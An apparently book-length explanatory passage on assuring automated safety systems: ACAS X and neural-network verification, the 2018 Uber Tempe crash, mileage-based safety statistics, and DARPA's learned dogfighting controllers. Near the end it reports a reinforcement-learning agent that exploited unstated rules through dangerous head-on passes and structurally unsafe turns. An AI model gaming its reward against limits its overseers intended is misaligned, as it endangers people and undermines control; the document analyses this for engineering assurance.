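Engineers wrote the rules in TCAS by hand. For its intended successor, ACAS X, they instead describe how encounters unfold and how bad each outcome would be, and a computer calculates the best advisory for every situation.

The description is a Markov decision process, a model in which chance and a decision-maker's choices together determine what happens next. A state is a snapshot of the encounter, including the distance between the aircraft, their directions and speeds, and the previous advisory. At each step the system can issue an advisory or issue none. The model gives a probability for each possible next state, because the pilot may react slowly and the other aircraft may turn. "Markov" means these probabilities depend only on the present state and the choice.

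The engineers also assign penalties to events. A collision has an enormous penalty, and an alert has a small one because pilots who hear too many needless alerts may stop taking them seriously. For example, the penalty might be 10,000 points for a collision and 10 for an alert. If an alert would cut the risk of collision from 0.05 to 0.01 per cent, the expected penalty is 5 without the alert and 11 with it, so the system stays silent. If an alert would cut the risk from 1 to 0.1 per cent, the expected penalty is 100 without the alert and 20 with it, so the system alerts.

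The real choice is harder, because the system can also wait a second and decide then. Dynamic programming solves this by working backwards. The computer starts with the final moment of an encounter, when it is clear whether the aircraft have collided, and then steps back one moment at a time. For each state *s* it calculates

*J*(*s*) = min over *a* of [ *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *J*(*s′*) ]

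where *a* is an advisory, *c* its immediate cost, *P* the probability that the next state is *s′*, and *J*(*s′*) the expected cost from there on, which the computer has already worked out. The result is a large table with a score for every advisory in every state. In flight, the system looks up its current state and issues the advisory with the lowest score. Its sensors are imprecise, so it weighs the scores of several states by how likely each one is. Mathematicians call this version of the problem partially observable.

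The table comes from optimisation, not machine learning. An engineer who dislikes an entry can trace it to the penalties and probabilities behind it, and change them. Whoever sets the penalties decides, years before any flight, how many false alarms to accept for each collision avoided.

### Where learning comes in

Researchers have applied machine learning to ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, which issues turns instead of climbs and descents. Its table takes up more than two gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft computers, so they trained neural networks to reproduce the table's scores. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues, 2017) describes a set of 45 networks that together need less than three megabytes.

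Each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation has its own network. Each network takes the remaining five quantities as inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It produces five scores, one each for "clear of conflict", a weak left turn, a strong left turn, a weak right turn, and a strong right turn. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

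These networks have an unusual advantage over the warship's classifier because their training labels come from a calculation, so engineers can compare a network with the table wherever the table has an entry. But the network also produces scores for points between the entries. Developers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues argued that no number of simulated encounters can rule out a fault between the tested points. The same limit applies to testing a driverless car by counting the miles it has driven.

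### Proving something about a network

Formal verification covers every point in a stated range. A toy network adapted from Katz and colleagues shows how. It has one input, *x*, and two nodes, one receiving *x* and the other −*x*. Each node applies the function ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*), which passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output is the sum of the two nodes.

Checking two cases is enough to prove that the output never exceeds 1 for any of the infinitely many values of *x* between −1 and 1. If *x* is positive or zero, the second node gives zero and the output is *x*, which is at most 1. If *x* is negative, the first node gives zero and the output is −*x*, which is also at most 1.

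Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, and each can be on or off, which gives 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. For any one combination, the network is a set of linear equations that a computer can solve easily, but there are too many combinations to check one by one. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs, which *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies as the main limit on the approach.

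Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, postpones the case-splitting. It searches for an input that violates the property, using an extended form of the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems. It temporarily allows mismatches between a ReLU's input and output, then repairs them. It splits a ReLU into two cases only after five repairs. It also keeps narrowing the range of values each node can take, which often shows that a ReLU must be on or must be off. After the program had split about a tenth of the ReLUs, this narrowing often settled the rest. If the search runs out of possibilities without finding a violation, the property holds.

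Katz and colleagues checked ten properties.

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. For a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 |
| 2. In similar conditions, "clear" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
| 3. For an intruder close ahead and approaching, "clear" is never the best option | 42 | Proved for all |
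| 4. The same for a slower intruder close ahead and moving away | 42 | Proved for all |
| 5, 6, 9, 10. A particular advisory is best in a particular region | 1 each | Proved |
| 7. With large vertical separation, a strong turn is never best | 1 | Timed out |
| 8. With large vertical separation after a weak left, "clear" or weak left is best | 1 | Counterexample |

In symbols, property 3 applies when

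1,500 ≤ *ρ* ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ *θ* ≤ 0.06, *ψ* ≥ 3.10, *v*(own) ≥ 980 and *v*(intruder) ≥ 960

and it requires that

score(clear) > min(score(weak left), score(weak right), score(strong left), score(strong right)).

Here *ρ* is the distance in feet, *θ* the angle to the intruder and *ψ* its relative heading, both in radians, and the speeds are in feet per second. A relative heading of 3.10 means the aircraft point in almost exactly opposite directions. The conditions therefore describe two fast aircraft nearly head-on, at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at more than 1,900 feet per second. They would meet in less than a second. The proof rules out an absurd output, but no pilot could act on the correct output in time, so the proof provides little evidence about whether the networks issue alerts early enough.

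When a verifier finds a counterexample, a person still has to decide whether the network or the property is wrong. The counterexample for property 8 confirmed a disagreement between the network and the table that had also appeared in simulations, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. For property 2, they decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable and the property was too strict. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so after advising a turn they may rate "clear" worst even when the intruder is far away.

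### What the proof leaves out

A proof about the network does not verify the sensors or the encounter model. If the measured distance is wrong, the network can respond correctly to that measurement and still give the wrong advice for the actual situation. The encounter model may underestimate how abruptly real aircraft turn. Even a network that matched the table perfectly would repeat any mistakes in it.

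Verifying the ten properties also leaves out the pilot. At Überlingen the two aircraft received compatible advisories, but one crew did the opposite of its advisory, so a proof of compatibility would not have prevented the collision. Even if pilots always complied, the properties cover only single outputs, and avoiding a collision takes a series of them, with a switch to another network each time the advisory changes. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with work on whole encounters to check that following the advisories keeps aircraft apart. A runtime monitor that takes over from a failing component is a separate safeguard.

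The proof also had a gap. Reluplex used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers, because exact arithmetic was too slow. Katz and colleagues checked that the rounding errors stayed small, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct answer.

### Larger networks

Verification tools have since become much more capable. Researchers compare them in an annual competition. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven in 2026. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates guaranteed upper and lower limits for each layer of a network from the limits on the layer before. If the final limits are too loose to settle the question, it splits the problem into smaller cases. It does much of this in parallel on graphics processors.

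The ACAS Xu networks are still used as test problems, but they are now among the small ones. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists them at 13,000 adjustable numbers each and an image classifier at 138 million. Even so, the paper describes neural-network verification as an open problem.

A network's inputs, as well as its size, affect how hard it is to verify. ACAS Xu has five inputs with physical meanings, so an engineer can write "close ahead and approaching" as five ranges, but nobody can write "a pedestrian is crossing" as ranges for the large image classifier's 150,528 pixel values. Having few inputs also makes it practical to divide a hard problem into smaller ones. Cutting each of five ranges into ten gives 100,000 small regions to check, whereas halving each of 150,528 ranges gives 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸. Even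 with five inputs, the check of property 7, which covered almost every possible position and speed, timed out.

With images, researchers usually prove local robustness instead, meaning that no change below a certain size to one picture alters the network's answer. This is useful against deliberate tampering, but the proof covers only that picture, and the original answer could be wrong. The networks may also have to be simpler than anyone would want to use. For one set of problems in the 2026 competition, the proposers cut down two vision transformers, a modern type of image network, to two and three layers. These classified only about 60 per cent of ordinary test pictures correctly.

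Rounding also remains a problem. In 2026 the organisers tightened their checks on counterexamples, because under the old tolerance one tool could prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. They now run each counterexample on a fixed version of the same software. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases could still give different results on other systems, which matters when an aircraft's computer differs from the one the verifier used.

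### What the regulators accept

Developers of conventional flight software show that every part of the code traces to a requirement and that they have tested each requirement. They can't do this for the weights of a neural network. The US Federal Aviation Administration, in *Technical Discipline*, accepts that assurance of learned systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US government research report, still found uncertainty about how to certify them with confidence.

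In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA says it wants to introduce AI gradually. Airways reported that the agency also wants to separate learned systems, which stay fixed after training, from learning systems, which keep changing. The ACAS Xu networks are learned systems. According to *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (Weitering, 2024), the roadmap has no timetable, while its European counterpart anticipates fully autonomous airliners around 2050.

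The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further towards detailed rules, though they are still proposals. In November 2025 it published draft specifications for trustworthy AI, linked to the EU's AI Act. A second proposal, due in 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*). In June 2026 the agency opened new draft guidance for comment until August (EASA, 2026). The guidance covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and operations with no person present.

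In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators that September, EASA sorted AI systems by their relationship with the user. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no real-time human intervention. A collision advisory looks like Level 1, but the pilot has almost no discretion to reject it. The agency seems aware of this kind of problem, since it warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough and tells regulators to ask whether the person's expected role is realistic. It also wants evidence about the training data, the system's limits and its performance in service, much of which a verifier cannot prove.

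Manufacturers are waiting for a common standard, to be called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it. In August 2025 they were aiming to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). In October 2026 it was still a draft, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page listed a new target of 31 December, with a companion report on reinforcement learning to follow in 2027.

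## The Uber crash in Tempe and the testing of driverless cars

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. KPBS (2019) named her as Elaine Herzberg, aged 49. According to NOVA Next's *The Self-Driving Uber Crash*, no autonomous vehicle had struck and killed anyone before. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if the software made a mistake.

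The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's records of what its software had detected and planned. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses these records to trace the software's decisions to within a tenth of a second.

### The last six seconds

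The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own driving software, eleven cameras, eight radars and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted where the object would go, using the object's recent positions and a goal typical of its label. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was normally to continue along that lane.

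Two design choices made it very hard for the software to predict Herzberg's path. Whenever an object's label changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could therefore predict that someone would cross there only if it kept labelling them as a pedestrian while tracking them, and it never labelled Herzberg as one.

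| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Who or what could brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Driver; software, within limits |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | Same |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Same |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Same |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | Same |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Same |
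| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Same |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Same; software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Driver only |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Driver; software may slow the car gently |
| 0.02 | | | Driver, who takes the wheel |

Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time. The software predicted at some moments that she would stand still and at others that she would travel up the next lane like a car or a cyclist. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when there was no longer room to steer around her.

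Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required very abrupt braking or braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could achieve on that road. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second, or until the driver took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the software braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and started to slow the car gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

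The delay probably made only a small difference to the impact speed, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the software had started braking at once, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph instead of 39 under that limit, and at about 23 mph under the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash. To avoid hitting her, the software would have had to predict her path earlier.

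### Who had the authority to brake

The driver could take control at any moment by braking, steering or accelerating. During the one-second delay, only she could brake, but the car did not alert her that the delay had begun. The first alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

The Volvo also had its own emergency brake, which could detect pedestrians. It switched off automatically whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have misread each other's signals, and because the car's brake module could not choose between conflicting commands. Before Überlingen, aviation regulators had left two sources of instructions in place without clearly ranking them. Uber avoided that problem by disabling the Volvo's brake, but this left its own software without a backup.

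Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on. The system braked 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided a collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the encounter on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a motorised dummy. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

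When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it left Volvo's emergency braking system switched on. It had moved its own radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo when each system should have priority.

### How much of the blame belongs to the driver

The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip. She looked down towards the phone for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's records showed that she hadn't touched it.

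An attentive driver would probably have prevented the crash. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and from there a driver had 1.9 seconds to start braking hard and still stop in time. Allowing for an earlier glimpse of Herzberg, the NTSB put the time available at two to four seconds. Investigators who visited the site at the same hour found the visibility considerably better than in the car's video, where Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before the collision. A police officer who drove the same car towards the site at 5 mph could see a colleague in dark clothes from 637 feet away.

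Blame quickly fell on the driver. Within days of the crash, the local police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault and that the driver might be charged. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. They later charged the driver with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received probation.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) discusses the crash as a possible moral crumple zone, Elish's term for operators who take the blame for systems they only partly control. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation and harms the operator. Elish thinks this is most likely just after a highly publicised accident, when the public can see the operator but not the designers. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive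 overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer, partly because months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the public heard about it.

There is a good case for holding the driver responsible. She had full authority and enough time to brake. She knew how the system worked, had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and was breaking a company rule against using phones. Elish herself accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because society cannot do the same with a machine. A safety driver who faced no consequences for watching television would also be a weak safeguard for other road users.

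But Uber had given her the job of watching a machine for rare failures. The NTSB cites decades of research showing that people are very poor at this, and that they get worse as the machine gets more reliable. Uber's cars had carried two employees until autumn 2017, when the company gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. According to Fortune (2019), competitors such as GM's Cruise used two. Uber had caught 18 drivers using their phones in the eleven months to February 2018, although it rarely checked the recordings from its in-car cameras. It still relied on one driver as its main protection in an emergency.

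The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. These findings seem fairer than the police chief's first impression. Elish's term only partly fits the driver, who had more control than it implies. It would have fit better if the inquiry had stopped with her.

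### Locating the failure in the software

*Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, divides a machine's decisions into perceiving, reasoning and selecting. The machine perceives by turning sensor signals into objects with labels and positions, reasons about what those objects mean and what they will do next, and then selects an action. Sparrow and colleagues wrote before the NTSB had finished investigating the Tempe crash, so they could only list possible explanations. The software might have mistaken Herzberg for something harmless, misjudged her position, predicted that she would be out of the way in time, or recognised the danger and left the driver to respond.

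The NTSB's timeline shows failures at all three stages. The sensors worked, since radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. Perception failed because the software kept changing its classification of her and never got it right. Reasoning failed because the software discarded her earlier positions and did not account for anyone crossing there. Selection failed because the software waited a second before acting and would not brake merely to reduce the severity of the impact.

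The failure in reasoning looks the most serious. Mislabelling is common in this kind of software, and Uber should have planned for it. An object moving steadily across the road towards the car's lane is a hazard whether it is a pedestrian, a bicycle or a shopping trolley. If the software had kept Herzberg's earlier positions each time it changed her label, it could have predicted her path even without the correct label.

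In Uber's later simulation, a car running new software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the time of the actual crash and braked in time. But Uber had changed the path prediction, the treatment of jaywalkers and the emergency braking together, and the new software also labelled her correctly, so the result can't show how much each change contributed.

Any test that records only the outcome has the same weakness. Suppose a car hits the dummy in 12 out of 1,000 staged crossings. It would score 988 whether it had failed to recognise the dummy, predicted the wrong path or braked too late. The first fault might need better training data, the second a change to the tracking code, and the third a new braking limit. A good score can also hide a fault. On most trips the software could lose track of a pedestrian several times without consequences, because the pedestrian stops at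 the kerb or the driver takes over.

Uber's road record shows how little crash counts can reveal about the causes of crashes. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's cars were in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. Another vehicle hit the Uber car in 33 of them, 25 times from behind. The way the Uber cars drove may still have contributed. Elish raised this possibility for a similar pattern at Google, whose cars may have driven more cautiously than the people behind them expected.

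To find a fault, testers must compare a record of the machine's world model, the information it holds about its surroundings, with what was really there. Sparrow and colleagues warn that this can be hard, because a machine may not store the world in terms that people can read. They also acknowledge that some AI systems do not clearly separate perceiving, reasoning and selecting. Investigators in Tempe could read the system's labels and predicted paths. They could also identify particular design choices that somebody could change, as with Patriot's criteria.

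Once testers have located a fault, Sparrow and colleagues want them to ask whether it is something to endure, a trade-off, or something engineers can fix without making anything else worse. The lost tracking history looks like the last kind. The braking delay was a trade-off, because removing it risked more false alarms. Uber reported no such increase after removing the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

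### Why random tests miss dangerous situations

Uber's labels show how quickly a system's state space grows. With four possible labels, one object can have 4¹⁰, or about a million, label histories over ten updates, and two objects together can have about a trillion. Most of these histories are unlikely, but the order of the labels mattered in Tempe, so a tester who tried each label once would have missed the fault. Speed, lighting, weather and the movements of other road users multiply the number further. Anti-lock brakes are much easier to test because they mostly compare one simple sensor reading with a threshold.

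Pollsters don't need to question every voter, and testers might hope to get by with a random sample of situations. This works only if the sample reflects how often each situation occurs in use. The true failure rate is

*R* = Σ *P*(*s*) *F*(*s*)

where *P*(*s*) is how often situation *s* occurs in use and *F*(*s*) is the chance that the car fails in it. A test in which situations occur with different frequencies, *Q*(*s*), measures Σ *Q*(*s*) *F*(*s*) instead. Testers could correct for the difference if they knew *P*(*s*), but for most unusual situations nobody does.

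Suppose a car fails in one of every hundred encounters with a pedestrian crossing at night away from a crosswalk, and never otherwise. If such crossings make up one in 100,000 of the test encounters, a million encounters will include about ten, and the car has a 90 per cent chance of completing them all without a failure. If they are ten times as common where the company later operates, the car will fail about once in every million encounters.

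Counting these crossings is difficult even on one stretch of road. Three months after the crash, the city of Tempe counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists in 24 hours near the site, but a musical event nearby had probably raised the numbers. About 16,800 vehicles a day used the northbound lanes. No pedestrian had been killed or injured there in the previous ten years. The frequencies may also change once driverless cars are common, for instance if people begin to walk out in front of the cars because they have learned that the cars always stop. In war, an enemy would look for the situations that the machine handles worst.

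Sparrow and colleagues therefore recommend using simulation and other tools to search the state space for dangerous situations, instead of relying on random samples. Uber didn't need a sophisticated search to find this situation, since it trained its safety drivers on a closed course with motorised dummies that imitated jaywalkers. The drivers also told the NTSB that they routinely met real jaywalkers. A deliberate search can find dangerous situations, but it doesn't show how often a car will meet them, so it can't by itself show that the car is safer than a human driver. Formal proof avoids sampling, but it works only for situations that someone can write down as exact ranges of inputs.

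### How many miles are enough?

The other approach is to drive on ordinary roads and count crashes. According to RAND testimony, a driving test like the one for human learners can check basic skills but not safety. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), RAND researchers Kalra and Paddock calculated how much road driving it would take to show that a driverless car is safe.

Let *p* be the chance of a fatal failure in any one mile. If every mile is independent and equally risky, the chance of driving *n* miles without such a failure is

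(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*pn*)

To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below *p*, testers need a run so long that a car with rate *p* would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of completing it. Setting e^(−*pn*) equal to 0.05, or 1/20, gives

*n* = ln(20) / *p* ≈ 3 / *p*

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so *p* is 0.0000000109 and *n*, the number of miles the cars must drive without a death, is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one death occurred along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. At the 2024 rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, the cars would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death.

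Even 275 million miles would show only that the car is probably no worse than human drivers. Showing that it is 20 per cent better, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it exists, would take about 11 billion miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate must be based on about 96 deaths. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the car's rate of reported injuries is no worse than that of human drivers.

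Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe loop about 50,000 times before the crash, so they may have covered as much as 560,000 miles. By the same formula, driving that far without a death could rule out only rates above about 535 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly 500 times the human rate.

The calculation also assumes that each mile is an independent test. Cars with the same software share the same faults, so a hundred cars driving the same familiar route provide less evidence than their total mileage suggests.

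### What a software update does to the count

The formula assumes that *p* stays the same for all *n* miles, but developers keep changing the software. Kalra and Paddock note that it takes many millions of miles to verify a change in performance statistically. After an update, it is therefore unclear how many of the earlier miles still count toward *n*.

Suppose a company has driven 200 million miles without a death, using twenty successive software versions for 10 million miles each. If all the miles count, it can claim a rate below 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles. If only the current version's miles count, it can claim only that the rate is below 30, or about 27 times the human rate in 2013. The company may reasonably argue that an update to the parking software has not affected how the car treats pedestrians, but it needs evidence about the software to support this. It can't drive the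 old miles again, but it can rerun old tests and simulate past trips with the new version.

Discarding all the miles driven before an update would be too strict and would discourage companies from fixing known faults, but counting them all would be too generous, because a repair can introduce a new fault. Companies also make many updates because something has gone wrong, and a company that restarted its count after each repair could report a perfect record for the current version indefinitely.

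### Driverless taxis in 2025 and 2026

According to Elish, Google changed direction after concluding that it could not reasonably solve the "handoff problem", the sudden transfer of control to a person when the software encounters something difficult. Its project became Waymo, which runs taxis with nobody behind the wheel. Passengers don't have to take over at the last second, but no safety driver is there to correct the software's mistakes.

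Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023) announced that the company's cars had passed a million miles without a human driver in January 2023. IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by insurers, cites company figures for 2024 of 20.9 million miles in Phoenix, 13.5 million in San Francisco and 5.03 million in Los Angeles, about 39 million in all. At that pace, Waymo would need about seven years to cover 275 million miles.

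Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers and says its cars are safer. Its mileage is now large enough to test that claim for injuries. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, a fleet with half the human rate of reported injuries must drive roughly 16 million miles to have an 80 per cent chance of showing the improvement with 95 per cent confidence. Showing the same for deaths would take about 1.1 billion miles. A large reduction in injuries is encouraging evidence that deaths have fallen too, but the two may not fall together, because a rare fault could cause a few unusually severe crashes.

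Human crash rates are uncertain too. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that official figures miss about a quarter of injuries and 60 per cent of crashes. If a company records every minor contact its cars make, comparing its total with police figures will make the cars look worse than they are. Comparing them with the national average may make them look better than they are, because that average includes motorcycles, country roads and bad weather, while a taxi company chooses where and when to operate. The fairest comparison is with human drivers on the same streets in similar conditions.

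Outsiders also depend heavily on the companies for data. IIHS found that other operators of highly automated vehicles publish little or no mileage, and that no national rule requires them to. Without mileage, nobody can calculate a crash rate. After Tempe, the NTSB asked federal regulators to require developers to submit safety assessments before testing on public roads, and to evaluate those assessments, which were voluntary at the time.

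Federal investigators continue to examine individual incidents, and the NTSB opened another investigation in 2026. These investigations can reveal details that a crash rate omits, such as the order in which a car's software changed its labels for an object, though they can't establish the rate itself.

Remote staff also complicate the evidence. A driverless taxi may ask a person in a support centre for advice, for instance when roadworks block its route. At some companies these people can only answer questions, while at others they can also steer the car. In either case, the crash record reflects the performance of both the software and the staff. If a company doubles the number of cars that each person supports, its earlier miles become weaker evidence of how safe its cars are now, just as Uber's miles with two employees in the car were weak evidence about driving with one. Remote staff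 are also a poor defence against sudden hazards. In Tempe, if the software had called for help as soon as it recognised the emergency, someone in a support centre would have had only 1.2 seconds to respond.

No single test covers all of this, so developers have turned to safety cases, the industry's name for assurance cases. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, sets out what a safety case should address, including the software, the people who support it and how the company monitors its cars in service. It doesn't prescribe a number of miles or a pass mark. Sparrow and colleagues point out that the armed forces already accept weapons that contain explosives when analysis puts the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a million or one in ten million, which is too low to confirm by testing alone.

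A company that writes its own safety case has an interest in concluding that its system is safe, but outsiders can at least challenge its specific claims. A safety case for Uber's test cars in 2018 would have had to include the claim that a lone driver would be watching the road when the software failed. Uber could have checked that claim on any shift, because every car already had a camera pointed at the driver.

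## Learned controllers in fighter aircraft

In September 2023, software that had learned to dogfight in a simulator flew a modified F-16 against an F-16 flown by a human pilot, over Edwards Air Force Base in California. The flights were part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began in 2019. The software was a learned controller, a machine-learning component that steers the aircraft directly. Engineers could compare the ACAS Xu networks with the table those networks reproduced, but no table of correct moves exists for a dogfight.

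### Learning by trial and error

ACE's developers used reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, learns from a numerical score, called a reward. At each moment a simulator gives the agent the state of the fight, such as the positions and speeds of both aircraft. The agent's policy, usually a neural network, turns that state into an action, such as a movement of the stick. The simulator then works out what happens next and returns a reward. Training adjusts the policy to make

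E[ *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + … ]

as large as possible. Here *r*₀, *r*₁ and so on are the rewards at successive moments, E is the average over many fights, and *γ* is a number slightly below 1 that gives earlier rewards more weight. Nobody labels a manoeuvre as right or wrong. Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the agents ran "billions" of simulations instead of studying reports of pilots' engagements.

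*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes one such agent. It had several policies, each specialised in one part of a fight, and a higher-level policy that chose among them from moment to moment. Its developers trained it with soft actor-critic, a method in which one network chooses actions while another estimates the future reward they will bring. The method also rewards some randomness, so the agent keeps trying new moves. The developers added curriculum learning, which moves from easier tasks to harder ones.

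In August 2020, an agent from the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator, according to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which hosted the contest.

### What a learner does with an unstated rule

In its earlier rounds against other software, Heron's agent turned straight towards its opponent, fired its gun, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. The Center for Public Integrity reported that pilots in training normally may not come within 500 feet of each other or attack head-on. The agent's developers had never trained it to follow the safety rules, but the human pilot it beat 5–0 had presumably flown under them for years, so the score may exaggerate the agent's advantage.

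To see why a learner would adopt such a tactic, suppose it scores 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no penalty for a near miss. A head-on attack that wins 60 per cent of fights averages 0.2, and a cautious approach from behind that wins 55 per cent averages 0.1. The learner will settle on the head-on attack, even if that takes it within 100 feet of the opponent every time.

Engineers could subtract a penalty for each pass inside 500 feet. In this example, any penalty above 0.1 would make the cautious approach score better. But if the head-on attack won 80 per cent of fights, the penalty would have to exceed 0.5. A learner will still break the rule whenever the gain exceeds the penalty, whereas a constraint excludes every action that would break the rule, whatever the gain.

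The same problem arose with the F-16's structural limits. According to Overt Defense's *First US Air Force AI Dogfights Focused On Safety, Confidence Building* (2024), the early simulations had no rule against exceeding them, and the developers added one shortly before the live flights. Human pilots hardly need such a rule spelled out, since they know that an overstressed wing can break. In a simulator without the rule, a controller can gain an advantage from turns that would damage a real jet.

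### From the simulator to the X-62A

The test aircraft was the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that four developers flew different agents on it in early December 2022, using simulated weapons against simulated opponents. DARPA had planned to fly smaller aircraft first but skipped that stage, which saved at least a year. Hefron reported no major problems, though the agents' results in the air differed somewhat from those in simulation.

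DefenseScoop (2024) reports 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Over those flights, the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, or almost 5,000 lines per flight. Good behaviour in December was therefore weak evidence that the September version would behave well.

The first flights against a crewed F-16 progressed from defensive manoeuvres to offensive ones, and then to nose-to-nose engagements. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, gives the closest approach as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, the aircraft were just over a second from meeting. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disengage the AI independently, but Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights.

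DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) called these the first in-air tests of AI flying an F-16 against a human-piloted one. Neither DARPA nor the Air Force disclosed who won. Hefron said the AI had performed well but that the outcome was classified. The published record therefore supports a claim about safety but hardly any about skill, since an agent could also have avoided any need for the safety pilots to intervene by flying cautiously and losing every fight.

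Josh Wallin, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, described a rougher transition in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. He said that many of the novel behaviours that had excited people in simulation led test pilots to shut the software off and end the test. This doesn't necessarily contradict Kohler, whose statement covers only the dogfights, but it suggests that an agent must avoid alarming the pilot who can shut it off, a requirement nobody wrote into the simulator.

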